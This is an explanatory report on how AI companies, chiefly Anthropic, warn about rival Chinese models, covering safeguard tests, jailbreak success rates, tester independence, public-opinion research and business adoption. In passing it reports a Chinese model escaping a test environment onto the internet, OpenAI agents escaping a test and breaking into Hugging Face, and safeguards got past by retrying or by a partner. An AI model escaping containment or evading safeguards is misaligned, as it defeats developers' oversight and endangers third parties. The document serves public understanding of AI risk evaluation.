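This evidence offers no reassurance about determined attackers. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with prompts, not by altering the model. UK AISI found that safeguards barely slowed its tests of open models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task, the testers could usually get past the refusal by trying again. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either.

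Models from outside China also have weak safeguards, which supports Hartford's best objection. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) reports how often attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons succeeded. The widest gap was between an American model, Claude Opus 4, where attacks succeeded 2–28% of the time, and a French one, Mistral Small, where they succeeded 89–96% of the time. Most of the industry did badly, with a median success rate across all the models of 33.8% for plain requests and 86.0% for the most elaborate jailbreak.

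*ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, reverses the usual ranking on refusing inappropriate requests. Chinese models scored 94.7–99.7%, while American models scored 39.5–50.4%. Some of those requests concern matters specific to a region, so part of the difference may depend on whose rules a model has learned. When the testers tried to trick the models, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90.2%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%. Companies in either country could therefore truthfully advertise the result that favors them. Resistance to tricks matters more for judging the danger from hackers, since a hacker who gets a refusal will usually try something else.

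### How careful are the developers?

Anthropic reported GLM-5.3's weak refusals and also accused Z.ai of "lax safeguards", which is partly a judgment about the company. CAISI and UK AISI test models, so their results can't fully confirm that judgment. A model may rarely refuse because its developer is careless, has little money, or sees little point in safeguards that users can remove.

Safety indexes come closer to measuring conduct. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. It gave xAI, Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. The panel therefore agreed that the three leading American developers were more careful than the Chinese ones, but it graded xAI and Meta about as low as the Chinese companies. Such indexes rely heavily on what companies publish, and these grades are a year old.

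Chinese practice has been changing. A Concordia AI researcher thought Z.ai's two-week delay was the first precaution of its kind in China. The delay was short, though, and Z.ai still released the weights.

Accidents are a poor way to tell careful developers from careless ones. In an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, raised a report that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment onto the internet, but OpenAI's agents had also escaped from a test that summer. American companies let outsiders look for flaws and then publish some of the results. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered. These disclosures are evidence of care, but they also suggest that the companies'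 own testing misses things. There is little evidence about how much testing Chinese developers do in private.

### How independent are the testers?

CAISI is designed to serve American interests. Its duties include assessing "adversary" systems, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The government gave CAISI that name in 2026.

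This gives CAISI a reason to find fault with Chinese models, but the bias doesn't always help American companies. In September, Anthropic warned that a Chinese model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, whereas an agency that wanted to advertise American dominance would rather report a wide gap. When CAISI confirms that a Chinese model is strong, the finding deserves more trust because it goes against the agency's likely bias. A finding that the model's safeguards are weak needs more checking because it suits both the agency and the companies. CAISI also reported DeepSeek's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which counts in its favor.

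CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own servers without asking anyone, but it needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased American model. It has voluntary agreements for this, including those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May. It also tested the abilities of Claude and GPT models using versions the public can't buy, with the outer filters switched off. CAISI's supporters praised it in the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) as "a trusted resource" for leading American AI companies. A tester needs that trust to get access, but it is less free to embarrass a company that can withdraw its cooperation.

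CAISI tests American and Chinese models, but the public now sees only its assessments of the Chinese ones. In June 2026 the administration told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The model assessments on NIST's publication list since then cover GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all of them Chinese. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, therefore overstated the change when it reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

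Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, although the president's AI Action Plan required it to study them. CAISI (2025) had scored Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for agreement with Communist Party talking points, but CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has no such section, a change that is hard to explain as hostility to China.

Politics has also affected CAISI's staffing. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor resigned in July. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that officials might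 alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring more money to the center, which gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

UK AISI has no mandate to promote American technology, and its study of open-weight models described their benefits before their risks. It too needs companies' permission to test unreleased models, and it has no power to regulate them. But it used different tasks from CAISI's and reached the same conclusion, that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Although the two institutes are partners, their matching findings are the best confirmation available for any of these capability estimates.

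### What would make a claim checkable?

Anyone who wants to check a company's claim about a rival needs to know exactly what the testers did. CAISI set a good example with GLM-5.2 by publishing its computing budgets, the model version it ran and which safeguards were on. It also reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks before reporting worse results on others, which made it less likely that a setup error explained the worse results. Companies could easily do the same, and they could also commit to their benchmarks in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

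The rival should also get a chance to point out errors before publication. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to this in their 2025 joint exercise, since each knew that the other was testing its models. CAISI printed Z.ai's claims next to its own results, but its report doesn't mention asking Z.ai for comment.

Comparing models in equal configurations is harder, because one setup can't answer every question. CAISI therefore ran American models twice, with their outer filters off to measure ability and on to measure safeguards. It ran the Chinese models with no added filters, the way they come when downloaded. Anthropic's comparison with GLM-5.3 included only "safeguarded" Claude models.

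Outsiders can most easily replicate claims about open-weight models. Anyone with suitable computers and Anthropic's prompts could repeat its attacks on GLM-5.3. Repeating the Claude half of the comparison, in which the same attacks never worked, requires access to Claude, which Anthropic refuses to sell to Z.ai.

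## Does the framing change what the public and customers think?

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI companies' warnings make people distrust rival developers. Critics tend to assume they do, but American companies' behavior suggests otherwise.

An experiment would be the best way to test whether framing changes opinion. Researchers would show everyone the same finding, for example that GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits, but randomly vary the source (Anthropic, CAISI or none named) and the framing, perhaps by including or omitting the benefits for defenders. They would then ask people how much they trusted Zhipu and whether they would use its models. Because each person would read a randomly chosen version, a clear difference between the groups would have to come from the source or the framing.

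No known experiment has tested whether the framing of an AI company's safety publication changes what the public or customers think. Experiments are uncommon in research on public attitudes to AI. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 works and found that nearly 60% used surveys and only 12.4% used survey experiments.

Zhang (2026), in *Data for* *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the experiment that comes closest to testing this question. In it, 635 Chinese adults each read a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. The description gives no results. The experiment measured trust in AI as a whole, so it can't show whether such posts change trust in a particular rival.

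### Does it matter who gives the warning?

In the most closely related American experiment, what a text said about AI affected opinion much more than who it came from. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short positive or negative one about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. Those who read no text gave an average rating of 8.5.

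Positive texts raised the rating by about 21 points and negative texts lowered it by about 29. The drop was 28 points when the negative text came from a scientist and 30 when it came from the news. Negative texts raised support for regulating AI companies by only about five points on a scale of the same length, so they changed policy views much less than beliefs.

The negative texts also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do for humanity by about 11 points. If warnings about rivals have a similar effect, a company that criticizes a competitor's model may also damage its own model's reputation.

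In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne studied 2,049 people who saw warning labels on false information. The labels reduced trust in the information whether they came from the platform, other users, fact checkers or an AI.

These results suggest that many readers would react to Anthropic's finding about GLM-5.3 in much the same way whether or not they knew it was Anthropic's. This inference may be wrong for two reasons. First, neither experiment included a source that competed with the company it was warning about, which is the situation critics object to. Second, Brodeur and colleagues' positive and negative texts contained different facts, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of framing the same fact differently.

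### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, complained that talk of threats to human existence draws attention away from existing harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits.

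Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which worried people more than catastrophe did throughout. One experiment found a possible reduction on one measure, but a larger follow-up did not replicate it.

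This is good evidence against Shoker's complaint as it applies to the public, but it doesn't cover legislators, who have limited time and may have to drop one subject to take up another.

Catastrophe may not be a very persuasive theme. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 people in which existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children performed best. A company that only wanted to frighten the public would do better to write about jobs and children.

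### Does it matter that a model is Chinese?

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested the effect of the developer's nationality alone. In April 2026, 403 American adults debated a chatbot that argued against their opinion on government surveillance or social media. The chatbot was always OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers introduced it either as "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, or as "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one.

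Before the debate, people who expected a Chinese chatbot had slightly less "human-like trust" in it, meaning trust in its honesty and good intentions (a difference of 0.26 standard deviations). They had just as much confidence in its competence. The label also had no detectable effect on persuasion. On average, people moved about ten points on a 100-point scale toward the chatbot's position, and the researchers could rule out all but a small difference between the labels.

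Some Americans are therefore a little suspicious of a Chinese model's intentions before any competitor warns them about it. But the introduction praised the chatbot as being at "the forefront of technological achievement" and mentioned no safety problems. A report of weak safeguards might have a larger effect than the label, or might add little to existing suspicion.

The missing experiment would not be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

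2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.26² ≈ 232

people for each source they wanted to compare. Any large AI company could pay for that, and so could its critics.

### Do messages about a race with China work?

Companies often present safety claims as part of a contest between the United States and China. In a survey for GovAI's 2019 paper *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers then at Oxford told Americans that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning. Some respondents also read one of three short news articles. In the first, a national security official said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

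Neither the official's message nor Hawking's did much to change people's preferences. Musk's warning led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. Such different effects from two warnings about the same war are odd, so the result needs to be replicated. The experiment was also run years before ChatGPT or DeepSeek, when most people had less reason to have an opinion.

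More recent polls suggest that Americans care about the race but care more about safety. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports strong support for American leadership among 2,000 people. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026, most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, described a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists. That poll deserves some caution because the artists want stronger copyright rules for AI.

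People can hold both views, and which one shows up in a poll depends on whether respondents have to choose. Therefore, a company that uses China as an argument against regulation, as OpenAI did in its 2025 letter to the White House, is probably not expressing what most voters want.

### What Americans think of the companies

Most Americans have no opinion of DeepSeek. The table shows figures from the polling company Morning Consult, published in May in *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026). The data in the first three columns are from March and April 2026. Net trust is the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it.

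| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6.0 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5.0 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | −1.5 |

Among people with an opinion, half distrusted DeepSeek, 44% distrusted Meta AI, 42% OpenAI and about 35% Anthropic. The gap between DeepSeek and Meta is modest considering that Congress, CAISI and two competitors had all criticized DeepSeek. Anthropic, which issued many of the warnings, was even less familiar to the public than DeepSeek.

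Safety publications don't seem to have given the American companies a reputation for candor. Laughlin reported that in a separate survey of 1,048 adults in May, only 13% agreed that American AI companies were upfront about the limits and risks of their products. A third said the companies dismissed or played down legitimate concerns.

Americans are also more likely to think China is ahead in AI than the United States. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36% said China was more advanced and 12% said the United States was. Another 18% said they were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. In CAISI's tests, however, the best American models are clearly ahead.

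Companies' warnings that China is catching up may not explain this mistake, because GovAI found a slight lean toward China before DeepSeek existed. In that earlier survey, 52% of respondents rated China's AI research above average or the best in the world, and 46% said the same of America's.

People can see China as the leader in AI without trusting its models. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Respondents in 11 of those countries saw China as the leader, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. The Next Web reported that China did not rank first for trust and drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Outside the United States, 19% of people said they did not trust an American model.

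People who already use AI may be less wary of Chinese models. In *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, Jiang reports on a 2025 survey of over 1,000 users worldwide by the consultancy Artificial Analysis. Among American respondents, 71% were willing to use Chinese models, but more than half of the American and European respondents would use only models hosted outside China.

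### Why a change in the polls proves little

If trust in a Chinese developer falls in the month after Anthropic criticizes it, the criticism may be the cause, but other influences on trust change at the same time. Gallup found that Americans as a whole became less favorable toward AI in 2026. Party politics also matters. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

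Opinions of China also change for reasons unrelated to AI, sometimes in the opposite direction. Lowy Institute's *Trust in China*, an Australian poll, found that trust in China to act responsibly rose eight points to 28% in 2026. Such an increase could hide the effect of a successful warning about a Chinese company.

The effect of these publications is also hard to isolate because companies publish when a rival is already in the news, as Amodei did days after DeepSeek released R1. Any change in opinion could be a reaction to the rival's product or to other people's comments on it.

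For the same reasons, a nearly flat trust rating doesn't prove that warnings fail. DeepSeek's net trust fell by only 1.5 points, less than OpenAI's, in a year that included a hostile House report, CAISI's evaluation and Anthropic's first accusation of copying. But without the warnings, DeepSeek might have gained trust, as Gemini did. The change is also too small to interpret. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand, and even with 5,000 in both months, the margin of error on the change would be about 2.2 points.

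Comparing countries would be more informative. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) tracked visits to American and Chinese AI websites in 135 countries from April 2024 to May 2025. With later data of that kind, researchers could check whether visits to a Chinese service fell more in countries where a warning made the news than in those where it didn't.

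### American companies that use Chinese models

Business customers have more reason than the public to read warnings carefully, and many use Chinese models anyway. The two House committees that repeated Anthropic's GLM-5.3 finding in their November 2026 report studied three of them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details.

Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarizes roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.

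DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

In the House Committee on Homeland Security report, the chairmen attributed such choices to Chinese models being "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems". They also concluded that no American open-weight model offered the same combination. Even a smaller business can save a lot. An American entrepreneur said that using Qwen instead of closed models saved $400,000 a year, according to SpaceDaily.

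Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. That is too harsh on Airbnb, because running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledged.

Many of the American developers' warnings also describe dangers to people other than the customer. If GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, helps a criminal break into a bank, the bank has a serious problem, but the model is no worse at summarizing support calls. A customer may even take the claim that a cheap model nearly matches Mythos Preview as a recommendation. CAISI's finding that agents running on a DeepSeek model were easy to hijack is more relevant to buyers, because hijacking puts their own passwords at risk.

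These cases don't show how common Chinese models are. The committees chose companies that used them and described the three as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Spending figures are also a poor measure of use, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The cases also don't rule out an effect from the warnings, because adoption might have grown faster without them.

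The chairmen compared Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei, which Congress had to spend billions of dollars replacing. DoorDash's experience only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. If a warning persuaded DoorDash, the company could replace most of the models quickly.

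Ordinary consumers rarely get that choice, because they don't know which model they are using. Semafor's *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* tested companies' chatbots with politically sensitive questions. A spokesperson said Hilton's was built on Anthropic's Claude, but it often declined or deflected, especially on China, which might suggest a Chinese model. The House chairmen proposed an "AI bill of materials" listing the models behind a product, which would at least let buyers act on their opinions.

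Pressure from Congress may influence companies more than public opinion does. The committees demanded documents from all three businesses. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a story in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who called the request politically driven and warned that it would raise costs. A company that expects such a request has a new reason to avoid Chinese models, even if its customers don't care.

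### Government bans on DeepSeek

Governments acted faster than businesses, but mostly over a different risk, DeepSeek's handling of user data. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on January 30, 2025, ten days after R1 came out. Texas banned the app from state government devices the next day, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices on February 4. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app that month and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices.

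These governments were mainly worried about data and national security. Domino Theory explained that the Chinese government could compel a company hosting a model in China to hand over what users typed. Airbnb avoids that risk by running Qwen on American servers, so its decision is compatible with the bans.

The dates also make it unlikely that American developers' safety tests caused the first bans. Italy, Texas and Australia had acted before Amodei discussed Anthropic's biological-weapons test of DeepSeek in his February 5 interview. OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of copying by then, but these governments did not cite copying as their reason.

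## Is the framing self-serving?

Critics who call AI companies' warnings self-serving mean different things. Some think the companies want rules that would hurt their competitors. Others think the warnings are advertising, or that talk of a race with China makes a race more likely. Anthropic is the usual target, although the complaint about a race applies at least as much to OpenAI.

### Do warnings lead to rules against open-weight rivals?

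Yann LeCun made this charge in 2025, in his reply to Senator Murphy about Anthropic's espionage report. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, makes a broader version of it. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he accuses Anthropic of using fear to get strict rules that only it could easily follow, eliminating competition from startups and open models. Sacks expects an AI regulator to have queues like those at the DMV, the office where Americans get their driving licenses.

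Amodei replied in August 2026 that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has favored exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or cover only the most advanced models. Kahn agreed that regulation doesn't have to destroy competition, since San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000.

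This is a good answer for startups, but not for the open-weight developers LeCun was worried about. Moonshot and Zhipu train models close to the frontier, so they probably wouldn't qualify for an exemption. The restaurant comparison doesn't apply to them either, because a restaurant of any size can pass a hygiene inspection, but no open-weight developer can monitor all its users.

Some researchers also doubt that restricting open models would make people safer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access alone moves the problem to "less visible and less governable spaces", because people can keep copying the files. It recommends combining safety tests before release with checks on hardware and legal liability for commercial distributors.

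The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, believes AI may soon be very dangerous, but he considers open-weight models the least serious of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier lab, probably while its staff are testing a new model, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. So people can share Anthropic's fears and still think it is a mistake to focus on open models.

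### Is danger good advertising?

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of Claude Mythos Preview that it was "incredible marketing" to tell people "We have built a bomb", according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times article. A customer who hears that a model could bring down a bank may conclude that it can certainly handle routine office work.

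Mythos got far more news coverage than other models released that year, but a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself would have been news however Anthropic described it. The company's annualized revenue grew more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, which Kahn, citing Bloomberg, attributed partly to demand for its coding tools. Altman was criticizing a competitor, and by September he was giving similar warnings himself.

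The investor Gavin Baker made nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and were making business harder for everyone. Amodei blamed a "crisis of trust" instead and said the industry had not yet delivered the benefits it promised. Altman and Baker could both be right, since a warning might impress corporate buyers and put off the public.

Advertising is a poor explanation for some of what Anthropic publishes about rivals. When it reported that GLM-5.3 built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, it publicized a much cheaper model. Its findings about safeguards fit that explanation better, since they give businesses a reason to pay for Claude.

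### The view from Fudan University

The Chinese scholars Yao Xu and Guo Borui combined these arguments in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), which analyzes a policy essay Amodei published in June. They argued that safety claims and commercial interests are "not necessarily in opposition" and can strengthen each other, but did not accuse him of inventing the dangers.

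Critics argued that investors can count a reputation for safety when they value a company, which mattered because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Mandatory testing would make that reputation worth more, since Anthropic already pays for extensive tests and its competitors would have to start paying for them.

Yao and Guo expected the costs to fall on startups, universities and open-source developers. But the proposal they quoted covers only models "above a threshold of compute" (the computing power used in training). Few startups and hardly any universities would train models above a high threshold. Their argument applies better to large developers of open-weight models.

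They also thought Amodei was trying to repair relations with the Trump administration. They noted that he wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, although the weapons are also dangerous abroad. That is a fair criticism of the proposal, but his motive is less certain. In February the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after a fight over using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. If Anthropic had cared mainly about pleasing the government, it could have given in then.

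### Does talk of a race speed up the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, argues that the race between the United States and China for global dominance in AI began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. Many of the people who promote it "stand to benefit from it directly", for example through investments and looser rules, he wrote in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He fears that the fiction could come true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to start if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

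American technology companies have used China in this way since before ChatGPT existed. The examples in the table come from the AI Now Institute (for Sandberg) and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

| Year | Who invoked China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | billions in government funding |
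| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | fewer limits on technology such as facial recognition |
| 2019 | Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook | no breakup of large technology companies |
| 2024 | a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | defeat of a California bill requiring safety tests |
| 2024 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | limits on rivals' access to chips |
| 2025 | OpenAI | faster data center construction and looser copyright rules |

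The New Yorker reported that Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2025 Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

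Anthropic and Nvidia agree that there is a race, but Anthropic wants fewer chips to reach China, while Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

It is harder to show that the race is a fiction. Transformer observed that China's most comprehensive AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. But the heads of several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, have said they want to build AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also acknowledges that outsiders can't see what officials in Beijing discuss among themselves. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of earlier research, found that the story of a race comes largely from officials and policy commentators who see AI as a matter of national security, so companies did not create it alone.

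There is little direct evidence that talk of a race makes China race. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, recalled a complaint from a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai. The participant said the American AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. That is only one conversation, but it describes the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about.

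Presenting AI as a contest with China strengthens Anthropic's case for chip controls, but it can also weaken the company's case for regulation in Washington. Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, ABC News reported, and David Sacks opposes an AI regulator partly because China would not accept the same limits. A company calculating only its own advantage would probably have noticed this drawback, which suggests that the framing is not purely self-serving.

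### Critics who share Anthropic's fears

Some of Anthropic's harshest critics think AI could cause a catastrophe. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, and the share sale raised more than $81 billion. The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff, and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

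The signatories can't all mean the same thing by "self-serving regulation". They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that has long warned about superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People on Verdon's side usually complain that Anthropic wants too much regulation, whereas the organizers complained that it wants too little. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports their claims that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

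The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". If he is right about Anthropic, its sincerity doesn't make it a fair judge of its competitors, because a company that believes the world is safer when it leads will see a rival's progress as a threat.

Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models.

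### Do the companies believe their own warnings?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) called the theories that AI companies exaggerate the danger for profit "clearly false". One of his reasons was that experts who don't work for the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to be given more priority.

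He also pointed to people who had given up money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander's other main argument was that the leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risks of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that competition between developers could turn into an arms race in which safety suffered.

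This is strong evidence that Amodei believes AI is dangerous, because he is unlikely to have been marketing a company he founded eight years later. The survey is also good evidence that AI companies did not invent the concern, though the figures Alexander gave don't compare academics with company staff.

But neither argument answers the narrower charge about rivals. The survey results Alexander cited concern AI in general, so they can't show whether Zhipu is careless or whether copied models lose their safeguards. In 2013 Amodei had no Chinese competitors to warn about, and in 2017 he hoped to get competing developers to cooperate. He still thinks limited cooperation with China may be possible, such as on preventing AI-made biological weapons, but most of his China policy is about staying ahead. Independent experts can also agree with Anthropic about the danger but distrust the company, as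 several signatories of the November statement do.

Alexander's history is also kinder to Amodei than to OpenAI. He quoted the New Yorker's account of Page Hedley, OpenAI's ethics adviser in 2017, who proposed a coalition of developers to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one person's memory of the meetings, but it is relevant here because Brockman is the executive who warned about open-weight models after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

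Alexander added that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" if they were real. Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives that argument some support.

### How often the companies mention danger

The Financial Times counted words related to risk, regulation and restrictions in what each company and its chief executive had published in 2026, including social media posts. Ars Technica reports the results.

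| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-related words per 1,000 | 5 | 0.6 |
| "risk" | 336 | 30 |
| "safeguard" | 121 | 33 |
| "vulnerability" | 128 | 10 |

The rate in the first row is the fairest comparison because the other figures depend on how much each company wrote. But an honest company and a manipulative one could both use five such words per thousand. The count also combines warnings about a company's own models with warnings about competitors' models. It doesn't show which company has the balance right, since a developer can also serve its interests by saying too little about danger.

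The change over time is more informative. Anthropic's rate has roughly halved since 2023, while its products have become far more popular. If frightening people were good for sales, a growing company would have little reason to do it less. But a company with more products publishes more routine product news, which would lower the rate even if it issued just as many warnings. The newspaper published its count in June, before Altman joined Amodei's calls for regulation.

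### The government restricts Claude

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Fudan University, the company shut the models off for everyone because it couldn't easily separate users by nationality. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

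LeCun blamed Amodei's "fear-mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." The Washington Examiner opinion column *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026), by the conservative activist Jon Decker, quotes an administration official who called Anthropic "politically naive". The official thought a company that says its product might destroy the world should expect the government to get involved.

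The warnings may not have caused the controls, though. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had shown officials how to get around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had played down the problem. According to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, Semafor reported that officials also worried that an organization linked to China had accessed Mythos, but Anthropic said they never mentioned this when discussing the controls. Decker also wrote that the government soon put similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI used risk-related words an eighth as often as Anthropic, so a company could evidently face controls without frightening people.

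Helen Toner of Georgetown thought export controls were "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose, because they kept allies from using the models for defense (The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026)). The digital-rights group EFF criticized both Anthropic and regulators, saying that Anthropic had contributed to public anxiety by calling Mythos too dangerous to release and that regulators should be "cutting through the hype".

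If Anthropic was trying to turn the government against its competitors, it failed badly. The best explanation is that Anthropic miscalculated, which it could have done just as easily whether it was sincere or scheming.

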